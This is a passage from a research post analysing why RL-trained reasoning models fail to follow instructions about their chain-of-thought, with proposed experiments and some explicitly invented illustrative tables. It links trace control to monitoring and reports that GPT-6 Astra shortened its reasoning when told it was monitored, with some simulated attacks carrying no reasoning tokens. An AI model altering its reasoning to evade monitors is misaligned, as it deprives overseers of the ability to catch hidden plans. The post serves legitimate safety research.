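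The example also shows how spillover can look like better control. After training, 71% of the traces would omit the word when told to, but 70% would omit it without being asked. The difference is only one percentage point, so trace control is still close to zero.

Spillover rules out a strict version of the channel explanation, in which nothing learned about answers affects traces. A narrower version is still possible, in which the model shares vocabulary and habits between the channels but has learned to apply instructions only in the answer. For this version to hold, there must be a reason why habits spread from answers to traces but instruction-following doesn't. One possible reason is that training on answers teaches the model both to follow instructions and where to follow them.

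An experimenter could test this by training two copies of a model with rewards that depend only on the answer text. One copy is rewarded for never using commas in its answers, and the other for avoiding commas when the prompt forbids them and using them normally otherwise. If the narrower version is right, the first copy should use fewer commas in its traces too, while the second should obey the ban in its answers and mostly ignore it in its traces. If the second copy also obeys in its traces, it hasn't learned to restrict instructions to the answer.

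## Is the ability gone, or is it present and not expressed?

Before testing what destroyed a model's control over its reasoning trace, researchers should check whether the ability is still there. If a finished model starts to obey trace instructions when someone changes the first word of its trace, with no retraining, then it already had the ability, and the useful question is why it doesn't use it. This check takes a finished model and a few thousand samples, whereas a training run can take weeks.

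### Erased, suppressed or not triggered

The ability is erased if the weights no longer support compliance. No change to the prompt, the opening or the sampling would bring it back, and retraining would take about as many examples as teaching a model that never had it. Average trace control rose from 2.9% to 8.8% after 240 training examples, which Nishimura-Gasparian interprets as a sign that the ability was latent. But without a model that never had the ability, we can't tell whether 240 is fewer than teaching it from scratch would take.

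The ability is suppressed if the model can comply but a stronger habit prevents it. Removing the habit should then make the model comply without any other help. "Overridden" is less confusing than "suppressed" because "suppression" already names a type of instruction.

The model may still have the ability, with no particular habit opposing it, but the instruction may be too weak a cue to trigger it. In that case, a worked example should trigger it, as should starting the reasoning with a word that follows the instruction.

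Tests on a finished model can rule out erasure but can't prove it, because a model that never learned to control its reasoning text looks the same as one that lost that control.

### What the instruction does to the first token

Van Deventer and colleagues examined the start of the trace, where most failures happen. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think begin almost every trace with "Okay" and most of the rest with "Alright". When the prompt includes an instruction about the trace, these two words still account for 99.84% of the first token's probability in Qwen and 99.77% in OLMo.

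The researchers tested whether the instruction had any effect in failed traces on four tasks: capitals, numbered sentences, a marker before each sentence, and leetspeak (which replaces some letters with digits). They computed the model's probabilities with and without the instruction in the prompt at the token where each trace first broke the rule, which was always the opening token. The instruction raised the average probability of compliant tokens for both models on all four tasks, but their total probability never reached 0.25%.

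The instruction affects the model even in traces that look as if the model had never read it. It raises Qwen's chance of opening with anything other than "Okay" or "Alright" from under 0.01% to 0.16%, at least a sixteenfold increase. In log-odds, that is a gain of at least 2.8, and reaching a 50% chance would take another 6.4. A compliance rate would show zero both with and without the instruction.

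GLM-5.2 follows trace instructions far more often than these two models, and its openings are less rigid. Its most common opening, "The question", begins 77.7% of ordinary traces and 30.0% of traces written under an instruction. This is consistent with a rigid opening being the obstacle, but the evidence comes from only one model.

### Changing only the opening

Van Deventer and colleagues then changed the opening of the trace in two ways. In the ban, they prevented the model from using "Okay" or "Alright" as its first token, then let it continue as normal. In prefilling, they wrote the first 1 to 64 tokens in the required form and scored only what the model added.

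A ban can have a large effect because it shares out the banned words' probability among the remaining tokens:

$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)}{1 - P(\text{Okay}) - P(\text{Alright})}$$

Qwen gives the tokens that aren't banned a combined probability of 0.16%. If compliant tokens made up half of that, the ban would raise their probability from 0.08% to 50%.

The ban raised average compliance over eight tasks from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a worked example to the prompt as well raised it to 0.490 and 0.374. The averages conceal very different results by task. Each cell here gives Qwen's score and then OLMo's, with the instruction always in the prompt:

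| Instruction | No change | Ban | One compliant token | 64 compliant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3% / 6% | 51% / 78% | 88% / 91% | 93% / 90% |
| Capitals | 3% / 5% | 10% / 57% | 19% / 66% | 98% / 74% |
| Leetspeak | 1% / 2% | 26% / 5% | 87% / 57% | 97% / 67% |
| Numbered sentences | 0% / 0% | 1% / 4% | 79% / 57% | 95% / 47% |
| Marker before each sentence | 3% / 0% | 6% / 15% | 26% / 36% | 92% / 43% |
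| Marker after each sentence | 6% / 2% | 20% / 5% | 6% / 2% | 86% / 43% |
| No first person | 14% / 2% | 47% / 13% | 11% / 2% | 71% / 20% |
| Omit a word | 32% / 6% | 42% / 2% | 23% / 5% | 32% / 5% |

The Spanish result is the clearest evidence that the ability was present but overridden. With just two English words banned, OLMo writes 78% of its reasoning in Spanish. The ban supplies no Spanish, so OLMo does this because the prompt asked for it.

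For numbered sentences, the ban barely helps, presumably because the model replaces "Okay" with another ordinary opening. Prefilling a single compliant token, however, raises Qwen's compliance from 0% to 79%. Qwen therefore seems to have the ability, but the instruction fails to trigger it. This is weaker evidence than the Spanish result, because a model might continue numbering after an initial "1" whatever the prompt says. Van Deventer and colleagues found lower compliance when they ran the prefills without the instruction, so the instruction does contribute something. Still, the prefills are stronger evidence that the model can write a numbered trace than that it can do so on request.

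For capitals, Qwen seems to need both a worked example and the ban. It reaches 3% with the example alone, 10% with the ban alone, and 78% with both. Van Deventer and colleagues cite Arun Jose's September 2026 post *CoT controllability evals seem very under-elicited* for the finding that stronger prompts and worked examples raise measured control.

The experiment had no group with the ban but without an instruction. This hardly matters for Spanish, which no model writes by accident, but it does matter for first-person words. Qwen's rise from 14% to 47% could come partly from openings that happen to be less personal. The questions were also easy. Of the 240 combinations of question and instruction, 224 used questions from CommonsenseQA or ARC-Challenge, which test everyday knowledge and school science. Writing in capitals throughout a competition maths problem may be much harder.

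### Instructions to leave something out

The table's last row is the exception. Compliant openings barely improve word omission in either model, as expected, because opening with "Okay" never broke that rule. Avoiding the first person improves only with a long prefill.

One worked example in the prompt raised Qwen's success rate from 30% to 53% on word omission and from 13% to 59% on avoiding the first person. So Qwen still has the ability, but needs a different kind of help to express it. OLMo never exceeded 20% on either task with anything Van Deventer and colleagues tried, so it may lack this kind of control.

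The comparison across twelve models also separates the two kinds of control. Van Deventer and colleagues ranked the models on each task and computed Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree:

| Pairs of tasks | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two addition or style tasks | 0.13 to 0.88 | 0.61 |
| The two suppression tasks | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One suppression task and one other | −0.66 to 0.05 | −0.29 |

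With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, and half of these models come from two developers, Qwen and DeepSeek. The −0.29 correlation is therefore poor evidence of a trade-off between the two kinds of control, and part of it may come from models that discuss their instructions in the trace. The contrast with 0.61 is harder to dismiss, and suggests that there may be no single general ability to control the trace that training could erase.

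For monitoring, control later in the trace matters more than control over its opening, because a model hiding a plan has to leave something out, and it can do that in a trace that starts with "Okay". Van Deventer and colleagues argue that current benchmarks may therefore understate how much control models have later in the trace. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included a crude form of omission. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model sometimes wrote far fewer reasoning tokens when told that its trace was being monitored, and some of its successful simulated attacks had no reasoning tokens.

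### The steering vector

The lightly checked steering-vector experiment on GPT-OSS-20B tests the same question by changing the model's internal activations. An automated system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiment.

The system first repeated METR's fine-tuning on this model with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights. Compliance with formatting instructions that were not in the training data rose from 1.6% to 13.9%. It then froze the model and trained a single vector $v$ on the same data, adding it to the model's internal state $h$ at the tenth layer for every token:

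$$h' = h + v$$

The 14.3% compliance it reached is slightly more than fine-tuning achieved.

The system used activation patching to find out how the vector worked. It ran the model with the vector, recorded what one component did, and copied that into a run without the vector. Copying only the attention patterns from heads in six late layers recovered more than 70% of the gain. These patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attention to the parts of the instruction that don't name the format stayed about the same.

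Redwood Research concludes that a single vector is too simple to install a new skill, so the model probably had the ability and wasn't attending to the request. This fits the finding that instructions shift the first-token probabilities, but not enough to produce compliance. However, about 86% of traces still failed with the vector, and the gains were concentrated in a few tasks. The vector also made the model wordier and more prone to degenerate output. A simpler vector, the average internal state in compliant traces minus the average in non-compliant ones, helped on the kinds of instruction used to build it but scored 0% on held-out formatting. This was a natural way to look for a ready-made "comply" direction, if the model has one, but it did not find one that worked across kinds of instruction.

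#### A small repair and a small injury

A commenter on the post objected that RL itself makes a low-rank change to the weights. The rank of a weight update is the number of independent directions it needs:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i b_i^{\top}$$

When $r$ is small, the update changes how the layer responds to only a few patterns in its input. If RL removed trace control with such an update, another small update could plausibly restore it. Restoring control easily would then show that RL's change was small, but not that the ability had survived.

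Researchers disagree about whether RL updates are low-rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as "low-rank yet effective" and attributes this partly to training on the model's own outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that RL often leaves more than 70% of parameters unchanged, but that the changes it makes are nearly full-rank. Both could be right, because a matrix can have full rank and still have most of its effect along a few directions.

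The objection holds either way, because small vectors can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites earlier work in which one vector per layer, trained by RL with all other weights frozen, matched fully tuned models. In one maths comparison from *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), full tuning raised the score from 0.63 to 68.57 and steering raised it to 69.56. In another, full tuning raised it from 1.08 to 52.12, but steering raised it only to 45.24.

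Redwood Research could reply that no vector taught these models arithmetic, so RL must mostly have brought out abilities they already had. That seems likely when the score starts at 0.63. But the "too simple to install a new skill" argument then depends on a general view of what RL does, which the steering experiment can't support. The ban on "Okay" avoids this problem because it adds no trained parameters.

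### What is left of each explanation

The explanation given at the start now has the best evidence for addition and style instructions. The cause is still unknown because the results come from models that had already finished training.

The drift explanation has two versions. One is that the weight changes damaged the model's ability to write a compliant trace, but then a new opening shouldn't help, and for Spanish it helps greatly. The other is that the changes only made the opening more and more certain, which fits everything in the table except the suppression rows.

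Under the selection hypothesis, the model may still have the ability, but RL taught it not to use it. This requires that compliance lowers accuracy, and Van Deventer and colleagues scored compliance without regard to whether the answers were right. Anyone repeating the experiment could record accuracy with and without the ban. If Spanish traces written under the ban lead to correct answers as often as English ones written under it, selection becomes a much less plausible explanation for that instruction.

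The length of the reasoning seems a weak explanation for the failure to write in capitals, at least on easy questions. When given 64 tokens of reasoning already in capitals, Qwen wrote 98% of its remaining letters in capitals, so it could keep following the rule once it had started.

Instructions raise the probability of compliant tokens at the very start of text marked as thinking, so it is hard to maintain a strict form of the channel explanation, in which instructions have no effect on that text. A milder form is still possible, in which the thinking marker makes "Okay" nearly certain. The channel and opening explanations would then describe two steps of the same failure.

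The version of early loss in which the model never learned to control its trace now looks doubtful, again with the possible exception of suppression instructions. It is still unknown whether the stock opening took over during SFT or RL.

The premise that RL reduces control is also in some doubt. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that RL and model-generated data can increase control. That would be hard to explain if outcome-only RL necessarily erased trace control, but RL could shift control in either direction if it changes how readily the model uses an ability it has.

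### The same test at successive checkpoints

Nobody appears to have applied these interventions to successive checkpoints of one RL run, although Olmo 3's public checkpoints would allow it. Such a test could show whether the model loses the ability to control its reasoning text or only becomes rigid in how it starts that text.

Take an instruction that the first token can break, such as capitals. Let $o$ be the probability that the trace opens compliantly and $m$ the chance that the rest complies once it has. Trace control is then

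$$C = o \times m$$

An ordinary benchmark measures only $C$. The first-token probabilities give $o$, and prefilling gives an estimate of $m$. If RL lowers $o$ from 50% to 1% and $m$ from 80% to 60%, $C$ falls from 40% to 0.6%. On a log scale, the drop in $o$ accounts for 93% of that fall.

These invented results show how the outcomes would differ:

| Control, before → after RL | Control given a compliant opening | Interpretation |
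|---|---|---|
| 40% → 1% | 80% → 80% | RL fixed the opening and left the ability intact |
| 40% → 1% | 80% → 3% | RL erased the ability, or buried it too deep for an opening to reach |
| 2% → 1% | 80% → 80% | The opening was already fixed before RL |
| 2% → 1% | 5% → 60% | RL improved the ability, but the opening hides it |

The outcome in the last row is possible because a model that gets better at long, consistent reasoning could also get better at keeping to a format. An ordinary checkpoint sweep would miss this improvement because it would show a flat line near zero.

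The intervention has to be comparable across checkpoints, and banning "Okay" and "Alright" as first tokens isn't. If those words hold 60% of the probability early in RL and 99.8% later, the ban changes the later checkpoint's first-token distribution much more. It would be better to allow only compliant first tokens and sample from them using each checkpoint's own probabilities.

Prefilling can also stop a model from doing something it can otherwise do. GLM-5.2 numbered its sentences 77% of the time without a prefill, but only 5% of the time after a one-token prefill. If later checkpoints are more sensitive to unfamiliar text, prefilling would make it look as if RL had removed the ability. The experimenter can reduce this risk by taking an ordinary trace from the checkpoint being tested and using its first words, converted to capitals, as the prefill. A control group should get the same words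 unchanged, which ought to have no effect.

Every condition should run with and without the instruction. If a checkpoint continues in capitals equally often either way, $m$ measures its tendency to continue a pattern, and the instruction contributes nothing. Suppression instructions need a different intervention, since openings hardly affect compliance with them. Worked examples are the obvious choice because they helped Qwen so much.

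It would take very little compute to check first whether "Okay" already dominates before RL. Getting the first-token probabilities requires one pass through the model per prompt and no generated trace, so testing 240 prompts with and without instructions at 16 checkpoints would take 7,680 passes. If the share of "Okay" climbs from 30% to 99% during the run, the full experiment is worth doing.

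## Does keeping the model close to its starting point preserve control?

If drift causes the loss of trace control, a larger KL coefficient β should help preserve that control by keeping the model closer to its starting checkpoint. No published study appears to have tested this. The available evidence comes from theory and from research on how RL affects other abilities.

### The KL sweep

The experimenter starts several RL runs from one checkpoint that follows some instructions about its reasoning trace. The runs differ only in β, which could be 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Each setting needs at least two or three random seeds.

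A strong penalty also slows learning, which makes it look more protective than it is. In these invented results, the starting model has 50% accuracy and 40% trace control:

| β | Accuracy at step 1,000 | Control at step 1,000 | Control when accuracy reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 16% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 25% | 25% |

At step 1,000, the strongest penalty seems to have halved the loss of control. At equal accuracy, however, control is the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty only delayed the loss by slowing training. If control at 60% accuracy had been 24% without the penalty and 38% with the strongest one, the penalty would have helped preserve control.

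A third comparison plots control against KL divergence from the starting checkpoint. If drift from that checkpoint causes the loss of control, runs with different values of β should fall on roughly the same curve.

The reference model should stay fixed in every run. Some recipes periodically replace it with the current model, including NVIDIA's ProRL, the main example of long RL training in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these resets worked better in training than a fixed β or one that shrinks over time. But they would make a sweep of β hard to interpret, because the model could move far from its starting point in a series of short, lightly penalised steps.

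The experimenter also has to check that changing β changed the KL. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that Qwen3-1.7B reached similar accuracy when trained with and without the KL penalty, and took this as a sign that the model stays near its starting point either way. This is weak evidence, because two models can solve the same problems with very different traces.

### Penalising only the trace or only the answer

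The chain rule for KL divergence splits the penalty into a trace part and an answer part:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(z,a\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,a\mid x)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term measures how much the traces have changed. The second measures how differently the two models would answer after reading the same trace, averaged over traces from the current model.

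This split is easy to implement. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training programs often estimate the penalty one token at a time, as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token. The experimenter can therefore use one coefficient for trace tokens and another for answer tokens, and set either to zero.

If drift from the starting model causes the loss of control, penalizing drift only in the reasoning trace should preserve control over the trace, while penalizing it only in the answer should mostly preserve compliance in the answer. If the answer-only penalty protected the trace just as well, the trace and the answer would have to share much of whatever RL damages.

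Traces are much longer than answers, so equal KL coefficients give the trace a larger total penalty. If every token adds 0.01 nats (the unit of KL measured with natural logarithms), a 10,000-token trace adds 100 nats and a 500-token answer adds 5. The answer penalty can also affect the trace. If the training code subtracts it from the reward for the whole attempt, RL will favour traces that lead to answers close to the reference model's. Applying the answer penalty's gradient only to answer tokens avoids this.

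The same rule can separate the effect of the opening from that of the rest of the trace. Suppose RL raises the probability of starting with "Okay" from 30% to 99.5%. That change adds about 1.2 nats to the KL divergence, a tiny part of a 100-nat total, so an ordinary penalty hardly restrains it. A run with a large coefficient on the first few tokens and none elsewhere would test whether the opening causes the loss of control. If that run kept as much control as one with a penalty on the whole trace, most of the loss would have to come from the opening.

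### How far could selection lower compliance?

The KL-penalised objective also gives a prediction for selection. For any β above zero, it has exactly one best policy, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains:

$$\pi^*(z,a\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Before this rescaling, a wrong response keeps its old probability, and a right one has its probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$.

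Take a prompt with a trace instruction, and let $c$ be the reference model's chance of complying. Let $p_c$ be the success rate of its compliant traces and $p_n$ that of its non-compliant ones. The compliant responses then have a total weight of $c\,(1-p_c+p_c e^{1/\beta})$, and the others have $(1-c)(1-p_n+p_n e^{1/\beta})$. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds of compliance:

$$\frac{c^*}{1-c^*} = \frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-p_c+p_c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_n+p_n\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

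With $p_c = 0.6$, $p_n = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 148 and the factor is about 0.75. Compliance that starts at 50% falls only to about 43%.

Weakening the penalty hardly changes this. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches $p_c/p_n$, which is also 0.75 here, and never goes below it. Compliance would fall from 50% to 1% only if compliant traces succeeded about 1/99 as often as the others. If we treat the PolyMath scores as success rates, even the largest loss, a drop of about 22 points from 40 for Swahili, would lower compliance only from 50% to about 31%.

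In this example, the predicted loss of compliance still wouldn't be large if the averages hid differences between questions. Suppose that on a fifth of the questions, compliant traces always failed and the others always succeeded, while on the rest the two did equally well. That would give the same averages. Compliance would fall to nearly zero on that fifth and stay at 50% elsewhere, for an average of about 40%.

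So a modest accuracy cost can't produce a near-total loss of control by this route alone. The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The training prompts include trace instructions.
- The reference model stays fixed.
- RL reaches the exact optimum.
- The model can change the probability of each response separately.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose the model can learn only whether to comply, and can't learn which compliant traces will succeed. It then faces a choice between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the optimum for this kind of choice, and it multiplies the odds of compliance by

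$$e^{(p_c-p_n)/\beta}$$

If complying lowers accuracy by 20 points, training at $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies the odds of compliance by about 0.37, which takes compliance from 50% to 27%. At $\beta = 0.05$, the same accuracy difference takes compliance below 2%, removing nearly all of the model's control.

Real models are presumably somewhere between these extremes. An experimenter can get an idea of where by imposing compliance at random, both before and after RL, and checking whether the accuracy gap between compliant and non-compliant traces has narrowed. At the exact optimum with $\beta = 0.2$, both kinds of trace would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the gap would close, while in the two-option case it would stay at 20 points.

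#### When compliance costs nothing

If $p_c = p_n$, the factor is 1 for every positive β, and the optimal policy keeps exactly as much control as the reference model had. Without a penalty, an optimal policy can lose that control because, as Dymetman points out, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same expected reward, whether or not it follows trace instructions.

RL without a penalty might still end up close to where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, RL converges to whichever of the best policies is closest to the starting model in KL. The intuition is that RL trains on the model's own attempts, so it tends to adjust what the model already does. However, the proof assumes that the set of policies the model can represent is convex, which neural networks don't guarantee.

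A tiny penalty may not protect much either. Dymetman argues that a model that can't represent the ideal policy will concentrate on a few correct responses as the penalty weight β shrinks. If those responses happen to be in ordinary prose, compliance disappears even though complying never lowered accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove.

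The ideal policy, which always succeeds and otherwise stays as close as possible to the reference model, has a KL of $\log(1/A)$ from it, where $A$ is the reference model's success rate. This is the least drift needed to always succeed. For a question that the reference model solves one time in eight, it is 2.1 nats for the whole response. If the trained model has moved 100 nats, most of that movement wasn't needed to get the answer right. The drift explanation would be more convincing if loss of control increased with this excess.

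### The penalty may cover the wrong prompts

A KL sweep is hard to interpret mainly because training prompts rarely contain trace instructions. The penalty is computed on those prompts, so it doesn't necessarily restrain what the model does when an instruction is present. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a penalty computed on the current task doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

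The numbers make this worse than it sounds. If compliance falls from 40% to 1%, the KL on instruction-bearing prompts must be at least

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.40} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.60} \approx 0.46 \text{ nats}$$

If one training prompt in a hundred has an instruction, near-total loss of control adds less than 0.005 nats to the average KL that the training program reports, so it could go unnoticed.

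The experimenter should therefore also measure KL on a separate set of prompts that contain instructions. This measurement can't predict control independently, but it shows whether the penalty on ordinary prompts also restrained the model on the prompts that matter for control.

In one arm of the experiment, the program would also penalise KL on these prompts. The prompts should carry no reward, so that the arm doesn't train compliance. A comparison arm would apply the same extra penalty to plain questions, to check whether any additional restraint helps. The final test should use instructions that weren't in the penalised set. If the penalty covered capitals and numbered sentences, the test could ask the model to reason in Spanish or avoid commas.

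Even here, the usual $\beta$ may be too small. At $\beta = 0.05$, a partial loss of compliance that produces a KL of 0.46 nats incurs a penalty of 0.023, equivalent to a 2.3-point drop in accuracy. The penalty for a complete loss would be only slightly larger. The usual KL penalty is small when the model stops doing something the reference model did, and much larger when it starts doing something the reference model almost never did.

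If the two models are swapped in the formula, the same fall in compliance from 40% to 1% instead gives a penalty of about 1.2 nats, and the penalty grows without limit as compliance approaches zero. Computing this version requires traces sampled from the reference model, so it resembles mixing instruction data into training, which is another way to prevent forgetting.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

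The best-known evidence that keeping the model close to its starting point preserves control comes from *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or RL (GRPO with no KL penalty). They then tested it on six benchmarks of skills it already had, including IFEval. SFT improved the new skill but worsened the old ones, which RL left nearly unchanged.

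Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL between the starting and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-classification network, where measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34–58%. They also found that the sparse weight updates others had reported in RL came, in their setting, from a low-precision number format. Distance in weights therefore looks like a poor substitute for KL when testing drift.

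The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result surprising because KL measured on the new task predicted losses on tasks where it wasn't measured. If trace control behaved the same way, KL on plain maths questions would predict the loss of that control, and using the wrong prompts would be a less serious problem.

One experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues comes closer than a correlation to establishing that lowering KL prevents forgetting. They used SFT to train the small network on labels chosen to give perfect accuracy with the least possible KL, and this caused even less forgetting than RL. Whether the result holds for traces of thousands of tokens is an open question.

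Other results are less favourable. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of IFEval on another. Each correlation used only six trained models, so it would need a magnitude above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a KL sweep in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, setting the KL penalty coefficient β to either 0.05 or 0. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same at both settings, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL resists forgetting because it trains on the model's own outputs, and that the KL penalty contributes little.

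This is only weak evidence against the idea that a penalty would preserve control, because there was hardly any forgetting to prevent. The two largest models lost at most 0.2 points on other tasks after GRPO in five of the six cases in the main comparison. In the sixth, Llama trained on IFEval lost 3.4 points, and the penalty did make a difference in that setting. A test on an ability that RL does damage could give a different result.

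Phan and colleagues observed such damage when they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning rewards alone, and its performance on a perception task fell by 7%. A KL penalty doesn't always prevent losses. DeepScaleR was trained with one, and its MathIF compliance still fell slightly. ProRL also uses a KL penalty, though with resets. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's second version lost 175 correct solutions that its starting model could reach and gained only 48 new ones.

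None of these studies measured control over the reasoning text. IFEval tests whether the answer follows instructions, and the *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* experiments used chat models without long reasoning traces.

### Recipes without the penalty

Sources disagree somewhat about how common the penalty still is. Tu and colleagues describe it as typical of RL with checkable rewards, whereas Phan and colleagues report that recent reasoning recipes often reduce or remove it to encourage exploration. Wu and colleagues list DAPO, VAPO and DeepCoder among the work that omits it, and Olmo 3 Think's RL stage also omits it. In Dymetman's summary, supporters of removing the penalty consider it needlessly conservative for long chains of thought.

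These recipes may have made drift more likely, but comparing their models with ProRL's wouldn't test that, because the recipes also differ in their starting models, data and length limits. Olmo 3 would be better for testing this, since an experimenter could restart its RL stage from the public preference-tuned checkpoint with several values of β.

### Results for and against drift

| Result | Interpretation |
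|---|---|
| At equal accuracy, runs with a larger β have lower KL and more control, and all runs lie on one curve | Strong support for drift |
| A larger β preserves control at equal steps but not at equal accuracy | Evidence against drift only if KL differed at equal accuracy |
| Control falls equally far despite much lower KL on ordinary prompts | Evidence against drift as measured on those prompts |
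| Only the penalty on instruction-bearing prompts preserves control | The ordinary penalty covered the wrong prompts, and the cause is still unclear |

The last result is ambiguous because a strong enough penalty on those prompts will maintain compliance whatever would otherwise have lowered it. The strength needed is more informative. Under drift, a fairly small β should be enough because the reward doesn't favor noncompliance. Under selection, the reward does favor noncompliance when the experimenter also rewards correct answers on those prompts, so β should have to be larger. In the two-option case where complying lowers accuracy by 20 points, keeping compliance at 45% after a start of 50% would take a β of about 1.

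## Does training on instruction data preserve or restore control?

A KL penalty holds back every change in the model's output, including changes that have nothing to do with trace control. Training on instruction-following examples during RL is a more targeted way to protect that control. Comparing which kinds of examples work would also give evidence about why control falls. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for trace control, but several groups have retrained finished models to follow trace instructions, and one has added instruction data to RL and measured a different property of the trace.

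### Four training mixtures

The experimenter starts four copies of the same RL run from a checkpoint that follows some trace instructions. One copy gets no added data. The other three take a supervised step on added examples after each RL update, with the same number of trained tokens for each copy.

| Added examples | Drift predicts | Channel predicts | Selection predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Control falls | No particular change | Control falls |
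| Ordinary text without instructions | Control falls slightly less | Same as no added data | Same as no added data |
| Instructions about the answer | Control falls much less | Same as no added data | Same as no added data |
| Instructions about the trace | Control falls much less | Control rises | Control holds, at a cost in accuracy, until the mixing stops |

The drift explanation predicts that training on answer instructions also helps, but this assumes that traces and answers rely on the same weights. If they don't, drift and the channel explanation both predict that only trace instructions help, so the answer examples can't distinguish between them.

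The copy trained on ordinary text serves as a comparison, because training on any text sampled from the starting checkpoint pulls the model back toward that checkpoint. Without this comparison, an experimenter couldn't tell whether control survived because the model practised following instructions or because it stayed closer to the checkpoint.

All three sets of examples should use the same questions and the starting checkpoint's responses. For the trace set, the experimenter adds an instruction to the prompt and edits the trace to follow it. For the answer set, the experimenter edits the answer instead.

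Each example in the answer set pairs an instruction in the prompt with a trace written in the usual way. Training on those traces could teach the model that instructions don't apply to its trace, which would bias the result towards the channel explanation. Training only on the answer tokens avoids this, but it takes many more examples to reach the same token count. Questions with short traces and fairly long answers would therefore suit the experiment best.

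The test should use instructions that appear in none of the sets. Otherwise, the model could improve just by memorising a few formats.

Training on data that includes instructions about the answer doesn't have to damage a model's other skills. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two models on about 22,000 instruction-following examples, rewarding compliance. The models then followed unfamiliar constraints better, and their general capabilities were unaffected.

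### Mixing during RL or repairing afterwards

Researchers can also fine-tune the model briefly on the same examples after RL. If mixing them in during RL leaves the model with much more control than fine-tuning on them afterwards, then preventing the loss is easier than reversing it. Equal results would suggest that RL did little lasting damage.

Both models should then continue with outcome-only RL and no further instruction data. Control should fade under selection, but also under drift, since nothing maintains it any longer. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can run one version with trace instructions in some of the later RL prompts, without rewarding compliance, and another version without them. If control fell from 40% to 15% with the instructions but only to 36% without them, that would favour selection, because the reward can penalise compliance directly only when a prompt asks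 for it. A fall to 30% in both versions would favour drift.

A drop in accuracy doesn't establish selection either, because fine-tuning on almost any narrow set of examples can lower accuracy. The relevant measure is how much more accuracy the model loses when fine-tuned on trace instructions than when fine-tuned on ordinary text.

### METR's 240 examples

Nishimura-Gasparian reports the broadest results on repair. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on ReasonIF's six kinds of instruction raised average compliance from 2.9% to 8.8% on 900 question-answering items from CoT-Control. The fine-tuning used 240 examples, or roughly 100,000 to 300,000 tokens.

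Each model was trained on edited versions of its own traces. Nishimura-Gasparian ran the model without a trace instruction, then added one to the prompt and edited the trace to follow it. Simple rules were enough to capitalise letters, delete commas, add a disclaimer or wrap the text in JSON. GPT-4.1 translated traces into other languages and shortened them to meet word limits.

The GPT-OSS models improved more than the Qwen models. The largest increases in compliance were on instructions to write in upper or lower case, omit words, or add given sentences. Compliance fell on ReasonIF's word limits and on an instruction not to think about the question at all.

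#### How different were the benchmarks?

Both benchmarks include an instruction to write in capital letters. When Nishimura-Gasparian left that instruction out, the average gain fell only from 5.9 to 5.0 points, so most of the gain didn't come from this overlap.

Some of the remaining instructions still closely resemble the training data. Writing in lower case is similar to writing in upper case, and putting a given sentence at both ends of the trace is similar to ending with a disclaimer. One transcript labelled as CoT-Control contains an instruction to reason without commas, which the models had practised. Among the instruction types with the largest gains, only omitting words looks clearly different from the training examples, and that gain has another possible cause.

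#### Less talk about the instruction

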